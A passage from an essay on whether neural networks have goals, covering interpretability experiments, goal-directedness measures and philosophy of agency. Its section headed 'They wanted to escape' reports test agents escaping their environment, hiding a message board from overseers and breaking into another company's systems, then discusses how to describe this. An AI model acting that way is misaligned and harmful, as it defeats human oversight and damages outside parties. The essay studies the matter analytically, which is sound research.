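where *d* is A's score minus B's. This formula requires an agent's preferences to fit together. If it chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it has to choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the rest.

The agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first target after the second stage of training, even when the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second target's other feature much less, so reversing the order of training could produce different preferences. Brown and Young modelled these preferences with a few hidden variables but did not look for them inside the networks. An agent that heads for crosses more strongly than for red things would fit the scores without planning or representing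 an outcome.

### A maze network with two targets

Mini and colleagues examined the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five area. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

The network's choice of route depended on the maze's layout. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. A planner that compared route lengths would be unlikely to behave this way, so visible closeness seems to act as a cue that triggers one goal rather than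 the other.

The edits to the cheese-tracking channels were only partly successful. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability of each step on the direct path to a chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The edited network also sometimes did not head for its new target, just as the original sometimes did not head for the cheese. The edits therefore change where the network locates the cheese, but not how strongly the cheese attracts it.

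Other edits changed the strength of each goal. Subtracting a vector that represents the presence of cheese made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. Adding a vector for the top right-hand corner strengthened the network's attraction to that corner, but subtracting the vector had no effect. Making both effective edits at once produced both effects. This fits better with two mechanisms that compete for control of the network's moves than with one objective that weighs cheese against corner.

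### A language model in a grid world

A language model usually gets its goal from a prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, pursues such a goal. The model received a grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose one move at a time to get from a start to a goal. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's moves depended on the task rather than on accidental features of the layout.

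Objects that looked like goals did influence the model, however. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. On average, 97.2% of moves were optimal, but 75% of the non-optimal ones went towards the key, compared with perhaps half by chance. In another layout, a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, and the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt does not always override this association.

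They next trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. Given a square's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network was up to 75.7% accurate, but a linear probe reached only 39.1% on the same grids. The decoded goal was usually spread over several squares, though the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the real goal. Li and colleagues typically require a linear function, so by their standard this is weak evidence for a world model. The prompt also shows where the goal is, so the probes mainly show that a rough version of this information is present in the activations when reasoning starts.

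Another probe had to predict the model's next ten moves together. Before the model began reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is a weak baseline. A probe that could read only the goal's direction might often be right by guessing several moves that way, so the model may have represented only that direction, something like the Manhattan taxi's compass, without having a plan.

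Reasoning lowered the probes' accuracy on the map from 75% to 60% and raised it on the next move from 41.5% to 66.5%. The first few moves became easier to predict, but sequences of five or more became harder. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the general layout towards the immediate decision. The model may also keep less of a longer route in these activations because it has already written about the route in its reasoning.

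The decoded maps might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, as if the model had represented its own position or the goal's incorrectly. Chance accounts for some of these matches, because on an open grid two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers also replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer, either at the grid tokens or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it does not isolate a goal representation. Replacing a single layer had no effect at the kind of tokens from which the probes had decoded the map.

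### Why failed edits do not show that a representation is idle

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. Using probes applied before the model reasoned, they could always determine whether it had the key and located it to within one square 95.5% of the time. Yet the model sometimes acted against information it had. In three cases, it chose a direction blocked by a wall but correctly reported in a separate query that the wall was there.

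The researchers define the belief-action gap as the value a model loses when it doesn't take the best action for the situation that the probes decode. Suppose the probes put the agent on one square with probability 0.8 and on the next with probability 0.2. Moving up is worth 1 on the first square and 0 on the second, and moving left is worth 0.5 on both. Moving up has an expected value of 0.8, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.3. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the decoded position became vaguer. These figures are rough, because the researchers had to infer the values from the model's choices, and the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of new choices after reasoning.

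They then tried to change the model's decision partway through its reasoning by editing activations at up to 12 of the latest tokens, where a probe could read fairly well how settled the model was on one move. For comparison, they also changed the text.

| Change | How often the model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
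| Replace a small part of the activations with that from another decision | Never |
| Replace all the activations at these tokens (best layer) | 20.8% |
| Add a sentence asserting that the model's second choice is correct | 62.5% to 100%, less often when the model was more settled |

The targeted edit worked no better than a random one, but the model may still use the representation. The probe measured how certain the model was, whereas the edits were meant to change which move it preferred. A representation of certainty could affect whether the model reconsiders without favouring any particular move. The probe was also non-linear, while the targeted edit added a single fixed vector, so the edit may not have matched the format the model uses. The model could also still draw on the rest of its reasoning, which the edits left intact. The strong effect of one added sentence suggests that the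 text determines much of the decision. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that the edits they tested do not reliably control the action.

A failed edit is more informative when the same method succeeds on something else in the same model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports such a comparison for a language model's representations of surprise and of output entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Steering the representation of entropy hardly changed the actual entropy, but steering the representation of surprise changed it by roughly the intended amount. This is reasonable evidence that the model does not use this representation of entropy to set its output. Okcu and colleagues had no successful edit for comparison, since none of their targeted edits worked better than a random one.

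### Signals of expected success

A system that pursues a goal could benefit from tracking how well it is doing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to estimate the chance that a model's final answer would be correct. The probes needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which the researchers called value neurons by analogy with the brain's reward system. Even before the model began its answer, these neurons carried some information about whether it would be correct. Given one question that a model would get right and one that it would get wrong, probes on these neurons ranked the two correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for ranking by question length.

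To test whether these neurons matter, the researchers set the top 1% in a single layer of a Qwen model to zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. They also tested factual recall for one of the layers, where accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test and fell by 3 on another.

The model's maths clearly depends on these neurons, but they may not act as a signal of success. Damage has more chances to cause a mistake in a long calculation than in a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. They note that the value neurons may overlap with neurons with unusually large activations, and that removing those could do harm whatever they represent.

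Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, tested a similar signal more directly by turning it up and down. They used conversations in which Qwen3-8B has to discover a hidden rule, such as including a dash, from feedback of +1 or −1. They then calculated the average change in the model's activations from before to after it satisfied the rule, and used this as a direction for steering. On competition maths problems, steering up along this direction made the model less likely to abandon its approach, and steering down made it backtrack more. One would expect these changes if the model used the signal to judge whether it was on the right track.

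But the signal evaluates the current attempt and does not specify what would count as success. When Jiang and colleagues increased the signal on one of the options in a user's prompt, the model did not choose that option more often. Training can change what triggers the signal. After the team trained models to pick a particular word from a list, the signal was strongest for that word in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%.

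### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it is a natural place to look for new goals. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights as it learned to solve maths problems. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from 13 stages of training, so they could track the same features throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the late layers. The features that grew stronger mostly mark arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas.

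Much of the improvement was in formatting. When an answer had to be both correct and in the required format, the original model scored 5.0% and the trained model 17.5%. Adding the strengthened features to the original model, without reinforcement learning, raised its score to 19.2%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. A further 2,000 training steps did raise it from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the reasoning. But in a related model, the original version could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that the model solved only after reinforcement learning.

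Du and colleagues also found features that the model needs for arithmetic reasoning. Removing them substantially reduced accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain. Adding a fixed vector can apparently give a model a formatting habit much more easily than a multi-step process. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning to play a board game represented whose turn it was, but steering that representation never made the model play a move for the other side.

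None of these changes looks like a new objective, though the experiments were not designed to find one. In the Sokoban network, the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be built into the weights, and an objective built in this way would not have to appear as a separate feature. A small model also has little need to represent different outcomes when solving maths problems, so the results provide little evidence about large models that learn to carry out long tasks as agents.

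### One objective or many?

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found the best candidate for a goal signal that works across tasks. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, worked out how strongly it preferred each task, and trained a linear probe to predict this from its activations. By adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other, they could move the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%, whereas a random direction had no effect.

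The tasks that score highly along the direction depend on the character the model is playing. When the model plays its usual helpful assistant, harmless tasks score higher than harmful ones, but the order reverses when a prompt tells the model to be evil. A probe trained only on the assistant still predicted the evil character's preferences to some extent, with a correlation of 0.24, even though those preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the assistant's. Steering with the same direction also controlled the choices of the other characters tested. The model therefore seems to use partly the same machinery across characters to mark an option as preferred, while the context determines which options it marks. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of underlying preferences shared by all the characters.

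Nobody has yet found a single stable objective that a network uses across tasks. The language models have fairly general signals for preference and progress, but their goals change with the prompt, the character or the line they are writing. Even the small maze network switches between two targets. Brown and Young's agents come closest to having stable goals, since their early preferences survived later training, but nobody has traced those preferences to the networks' internal computation.

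A stable objective could also be harder to find than a changing one, because a probe can only learn to read something that varies across its training examples. Researchers could instead train otherwise identical networks on different rewards, swap parts between them, and check whether a network that receives a part takes on the other network's goal while keeping its own ability to plan.

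## Does internal planning make a network an agent?

The Sokoban network forms plans that determine its moves, but nobody has found an objective inside it that is separate from its planner. Whether the network is an agent therefore depends partly on whether a system must represent its goals internally to have them. Philosophers give two main answers. On the predictive view, which Daniel Dennett developed, a system has goals if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Structural views also require the behaviour to come from internal states that represent goals and guide action.

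### Goals as predictions and goals as causes

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts from the state of the system's parts and the laws of physics. The design stance is quicker, since someone who knows what an alarm clock is for can predict when it will ring without knowing anything about its circuits. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as rational, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act on those beliefs and wants. People playing a chess program usually have to take the intentional stance. They can't work through the program's instructions, but they can assume that it wants to win and will capture an undefended queen.

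For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is just to behave in ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts. A system doesn't have to be conscious or contain a particular circuit for each belief. Dennett did expect complex systems to contain representations, but he thought observers have reason to interpret some of a system's internal states as representing its goals only after they find that the stance works.

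Structural views require more than successful prediction. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains that belief-desire-intention accounts treat a reason as an internal state that causes an action, whereas Dennett treats it as the best explanation anyone could give of the action. Psychologists test for such causes in animals. Suppose two rats have learned to press a lever for food, and researchers then make them lose their taste for that food. If one rat keeps pressing and the other stops, the first is acting from habit, while the second had probably represented the food as the outcome of pressing. Before the change, attributing the goal of getting food to each rat would have predicted their behavior equally well.

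Structural views also differ in how much they require. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can act for reasons. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) treats agency as having several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy and long-term planning. On this view, a network could rank high on planning but low on autonomy, and there might be no single answer to whether it is an agent.

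### How much does a goal help to predict?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's criterion. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese either to its left or to its right. It can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. An observer who thinks the mouse wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes can give a move towards the cheese the probability

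eᵝ / (eᵝ + e⁻ᵝ),

where β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. If β is 0, the probability is 50%. If β is the natural logarithm of 2, the probability is 80%, which fits this mouse best. Many policies would get the cheese 80% of the time, for example by always succeeding on the left and succeeding 60% of the time on the right. The formula describes the most random of these policies, so the observer assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its rate of success.

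MEG is the average logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same figure for random guessing:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. The same calculation works for other mice and other goals:

| Mouse | MEG for getting cheese | MEG for going left |
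|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it, because MEG reflects how unlikely the result is to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The maximum score rises with the number of choices. A mouse that makes ten two-way choices, each with one right answer, can score 6.9, since a long run of good choices is better evidence of a goal than a single good choice.

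MEG is calculated only from a system's choices and their effects, so a planner and a lookup table with the same responses get the same score. This follows from Dennett's criterion, but it means that a high MEG cannot show that a network meets the criteria of a structural view.

### Ability and effort

MEG also rises with skill. A mouse with a poor sense of smell would score lower than one with a good nose, even if it wanted the cheese just as much. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. Their measure is

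GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the system's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. For example, suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 6 centimetres high. Random choices give an average of 16 centimetres. If a model can measure well enough to average 17.8 but actually averages 16.9, its GD is 0.9/1.8, or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still have a GD of 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

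Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the spring of 2025. The models worked in Blocksworld, a simulated environment with three to five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Each measurement of a block had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height, but a model could measure as often as it liked and average the results. To estimate *R*\*, the researchers gave each model height measurement as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task in which the model chose the blocks that were best according to height estimates with errors of that size.

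Most models did not fully use their abilities. They all measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height. It measured each of the five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Three of its readings were above 10 centimetres, so they must have been wrong, and its towers were not the best possible.

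High ability did not guarantee a high GD. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but they were no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. In this larger task, the environment sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes, but they performed close to the level predicted from their separate abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the main tasks, which suggests that GD measures something fairly general about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its performance still fell short of the predicted level.

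A model with a low GD may still have goals, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish tasks promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those aims instead. The method also assumes that the model understands how the smaller tasks fit together. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always understood this.

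### Any behaviour fits some goal

Some researchers have argued that capable AI systems will have goals because inconsistent choices waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each trade it prefers. Someone could keep trading with it indefinitely, and after every three trades it would have the same fruit and three pennies less. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes the link between consistency and goals precise. It shows that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the average value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Arguments like these are called coherence arguments.

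Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the Blocksworld study, objected in 2018 that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour, because the theorem places no limit on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are complete histories of what happens, a utility function can reward whatever the agent actually does, so even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function. The agent that keeps trading fruit may also be consistent, if it values trading. Coherence arguments support a conclusion about goal-directedness only if we already assume that the agent cares about something like money or fruit, and most of the conclusion comes from that assumption.

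The same problem appears in the table of mice, where the mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for the goal of going left, although it might just have a stiff leg. MEG avoids this problem only if the observer first decides which goals to consider, such as goals about the cheese.

Dennett replies that attributing a goal to a system must improve on simpler ways of predicting it. He imagined a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Attributing this belief and desire to the lectern correctly predicts that it won't move, but we knew that already. Laurent Orseau and colleagues formalised a related idea in 2018. They infer whether a system is more likely to be an agent or "just a device", and give complicated utility functions a lower initial probability. "It always goes left" describes the stiff-legged mouse as briefly and accurately as any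 goal does, so there is no reason to attribute a goal to it. A utility function that lists everything a robot does is an even worse explanation, because it is as long as the list of actions it is meant to explain.

This reply keeps the predictive view from being trivial, but it makes having a goal partly a matter of degree. Whether a system has a goal also then depends on which alternative descriptions we compare. Someone who could follow every calculation in the Sokoban network could predict its moves without mentioning goals. Dennett held that such a person would still miss a real pattern, since we can predict the network's behavior on thousands of different boards from the same goal.

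### Can any test identify a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no test of behaviour or internal states measures goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are weaker than they seem. In one, a mouse reaches a black hole whichever way it moves, so random behaviour is as good as any other. But if both moves have the same value, the observer's formula gives each a probability of 50%, and the mouse's MEG for reaching the black hole is zero. MacDermott and colleagues proved more generally that MEG is zero for any goal the system cannot affect.

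Specifying the goal exactly is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or not to be hungry. During training on CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level would have received the same MEG. Moving the coin separated the two goals, but researchers could always describe each one in finer detail. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a system fits an observer's model of it.

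Dennett could accept much of this, because he allowed that two interpretations might predict a system equally well with no further fact to settle which is right. But two interpretations that have predicted an AI system equally well so far may predict very different behaviour in a new situation, which matters to anyone who has to rely on the system. Looking inside it is one way to tell the interpretations apart before that situation arises.

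Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will work either, since different networks can pursue the same goal through different internal states. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals are undetectable, because the weights determine all of a network's answers, and anyone could identify its task by running it on examples of both. Sorting points into two groups also may not count as pursuing a goal. In Sokoban, researchers identified the path channels separately in each of five networks, without assuming that the same weights did the same thing in all of them.

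Another objection is that a goal may depend on the world outside the system. A mouse could find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. Animals may not need to represent a particular destination either. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice encode their progress through a task. A researcher who searched only for a representation of the final goal might wrongly conclude that the mouse had no goal.

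Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing how AI agents behave over time in realistic simulations instead of looking for goals directly. They accept that a simulation may become unrealistic as people find new uses for agents. Like other behavioural tests, simulations also cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions in every simulated situation.

### Reading goals from the inside

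Chalmers (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which calls for "thought logging", a running record of what an AI system believes and wants. In his example, a chess program's log lists, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of moving the queen there, and the move itself.

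Such a log has to record more than which concepts are active. If a network represents an earthquake, it may be predicting one, supposing one for the sake of argument, or trying to cause one. Chalmers calls these different relations to the same content propositional attitudes. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he also allows generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat can then represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. Having a goal in this sense would therefore not by itself make a network an agent by Butlin's or Dung's standards.

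Chalmers draws on two ideas that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents, information (what the state varies with) and use (what the state leads the system to do). A probe tests for information, and a causal intervention tests for use. He gives the example of a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. They could read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, and when they changed the activations to represent a different board, the network chose moves that suited that board.

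Probing for goals is harder than probing for beliefs, because researchers need to know the right answer to train a probe. For a belief about an Othello board, they can find it by looking at the board, but for a goal, they must already know what the system is trying to achieve.

Interventions can help distinguish beliefs from goals, because the two should affect behaviour differently. Suppose researchers find a state in the Sokoban network that represents a box on the left-hand target, and they activate it while that target is empty. If the state works like a belief, the network should treat the target as full and take its boxes elsewhere. If it works like a goal, the network should push a box there. If researchers then block the usual route, the network should find another route to the same target, which it would not do if the state only triggered a fixed series of pushes.

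Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes from standing ones, which a system holds even when it isn't using them, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, activations would encode active attitudes and weights would encode standing ones. In the Sokoban network, the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to exist only in the weights. In Chalmers's terms, the network might therefore have a standing goal even without an explicitly represented objective, although one would have to show that the weights do more than start routes at targets.

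### Where the verdicts diverge

The Sokoban network comes closest to satisfying both views. We can predict its behaviour on boards it has never seen, and explain why it abandons a route that fails, by assuming that it wants every box on a target. Its plans are internal states that guide its actions, as structural views require. Since it works out where pushes lead, it arguably meets Butlin's stronger condition too, even though nobody gave it a model to search with. Researchers have not yet demonstrated that it represents the goal itself. Someone who requires such a representation should withhold judgement until researchers have changed a target's position in the network's internal representation.

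To predict the network's behaviour, an observer also has to attribute the right goal to it. Someone who assumes its goal is to finish in as few steps as possible will wrongly expect it always to choose the shorter of two partly built routes. The training score, which penalised every step, is therefore not a reliable guide to the goal that best predicts what the network does.

For the chess network, the answer varies by position. The network beats most amateurs, so assuming that it aims to win predicts its moves fairly well. But in the puzzle where it could have forced checkmate with a queen capture, it retreated, and an observer would have predicted that better by assuming that it aims to avoid losing material. On Dennett's view, this is a reason to describe the network differently, perhaps as a player that wants to win but is too cautious. On a structural view, what matters is whether look-ahead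 produced the move. In this position the network ranked the winning capture first and then rejected it, so any look-ahead did not determine its choice.

When Leela's network plays the wrong move, its value output can usually identify the position after the right move as winning. By Everitt and colleagues' measure, this might seem to show that the network is not using its full ability to win, but it would need several forward passes to try out the moves and compare the results, and it gets only one. Leela's full program does make these comparisons, so on a structural view it is a better candidate for an agent than the network inside it.

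The predictive and structural views differ most over language models. When GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids towards a goal, 97.2% of its moves were optimal on average. On the predictive view, this clearly supports attributing that goal to it, with a small correction for its detours to collect useless keys. But researchers could not reliably control its choices by editing its internal representations, which on the structural view leaves open whether the network has that goal.

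The answer changes if the system includes the text as well as the network. The goal is then written in the prompt, where anyone can read and change it, and adding a single sentence to the model's reasoning often changed its decision. The model and its text together easily meet the requirement that a represented goal guides action, though they may have only the goals they were given.

It is also unclear whether the goals belong to the network or to a character it is playing. Dung and Thormann (2026) describe "roleplay" views, which hold that a character's beliefs and desires are useful for describing a model's output, although the model itself has no genuine mental states. The preference signal in Gemma-3-27B fits these views in one respect, since the tasks the model favours change with the character. But the same internal direction controls the choices of several characters, so something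 in the network itself guides those choices.

### "They wanted to escape"

The question became a public dispute in 2026. In July, according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment, set up a hidden message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed 70,000 of the agents' messages and found that agents had recruited one another, handed out assignments and given themselves up for the group. At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold these events as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations", in which agents became "giddy with excitement" and "desperately wanted" things.

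The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's account dangerously misleading. In a post reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), Seth wrote that agents do not feel, assume or want anything, and that they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". He thinks language that suggests otherwise distracts from OpenAI's poor precautions, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

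Seth's objection is strongest against words such as "giddy", which imply experience. Behaving as though one has a goal is not evidence of excitement, on either view of agency. "Wanted", however, can be a claim about what the agents would do. Gravity and the shape of the ground are enough to predict where water will go, but nothing so simple predicts that agents will recruit others to help them. On Dennett's view, the agents may therefore literally have wanted something. A structural view requires more evidence, since the messages are behaviour and may not reflect the computation that produced them.

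The economist Christian Catalini blamed training, saying that the agents were solving the problem developers had repeatedly trained them on. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments of this type, in which people try to explain away a model's apparent mental states by describing how it came to behave as it does. Catalini is right that the cause matters for preventing another incident. But training could have produced the behaviour by giving the agents a goal, so the explanation doesn't show that they lacked one.

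Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, takes a position between these two. He argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that people impose them from outside, whereas living things have their own. He does not think that having one's own purposes requires biology, and he sees "tiny hints" of AI systems moving toward it. Neither MEG nor a probe could by itself settle whether a system's purposes are its own, because that depends on where a goal came from as well as whether the system pursues it.

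Some critics worry mainly about who benefits from talk of intentions. Fortune (2026) pointed out that if the public believes AI agents act autonomously, the companies that build them seem less responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, finds the same tendency throughout the industry's descriptions of its models. In February, before the July incident, Costa (2026), in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, had criticised safety researchers for projecting categories such as intention onto models, focusing particularly on Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment". These concerns are good reasons to name the people who made the decisions, but they don't bear on whether the agents had goals, because a company can be fully responsible for a system that has them.

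Others think that avoiding human terms is the greater danger. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, found that the two sides did not divide by employer. At Google DeepMind, Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop words such as "suicide", while Henry Shevlin warned that people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive than they are. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that treating AI systems as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than the alternative. This is close to Dennett's criterion but goes further, because a system can have goals without resembling a person. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, fetched a key when there was no door, which an observer who expected it to be as sensible as a person would not have predicted.

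Comparisons with people can also lead us to underrate a model. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's way of doing something as not genuinely competent because people do it differently. For example, the fact that the Sokoban network chooses routes through a race between activations does not by itself show that it isn't planning. The paper also warns against concluding that a model lacks an ability when something else prevented the model from using it. These warnings leave open whether any particular model has goals, but failing a task or working differently from people is not enough to show that a model has none.

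Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea of AI as an individual mind. In Farrell's *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (2026), they compare AI to a vast epic, made from human writing, that can narrate itself and act out its story. The comparison might explain why agents under pressure write about sacrifice, since human stories are full of it. It is less helpful for predicting whether an agent will look for another way out after someone closes the first.

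Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with the research for Patel's essay, told Axios that it is extremely hard to describe the incident without such language. Mallen compared it to a class plotting to break into the teacher's office and copy the answer key. Part of that description is testable. If the agents were trying to get the answers, we would expect them to abandon the break-in if they got the answers another way, and to look for a new way in if someone changed the lock. Researchers can test both predictions in a secure copy of the environment and check which internal states change when the agents stop.

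## Do these mechanisms show that a network understands?

Whether a network is an agent is a separate question from whether it understands anything. A network can model something accurately without pursuing a goal. To list the legal moves in a board game, for example, a network has to track the pieces, but it doesn't have to try to win. A network can also pursue a goal without an accurate model of its surroundings. GPT-OSS-20B usually reached its goal in a grid, although the map that researchers decoded from it was rough.

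Many philosophers describe understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, which lets someone handle new cases and work out what would happen if something were different. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from this idea and ask which mechanisms inside a network could provide such a grasp. They assume that a system's internal workings matter as well as its behavior. Ned Block gave the best-known argument for this assumption.

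### A machine with a reply to everything

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that no capacity for sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers listing every one in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and replies with the second sentence. After the person answers, it finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and replies with the fourth.

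The machine would respond sensibly for an hour, whatever the person said, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it in advance. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they aren't evidence that the person copying the moves is intelligent.

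Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up a stored reply, don't amount to intelligence. His conclusion allows for machines that are intelligent without working as people do. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own.

Block says his machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because he is attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Someone could rescue the capacity idea by adding that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion of possibilities. But this is a condition on how the system works inside, so it concedes Block's main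 point.

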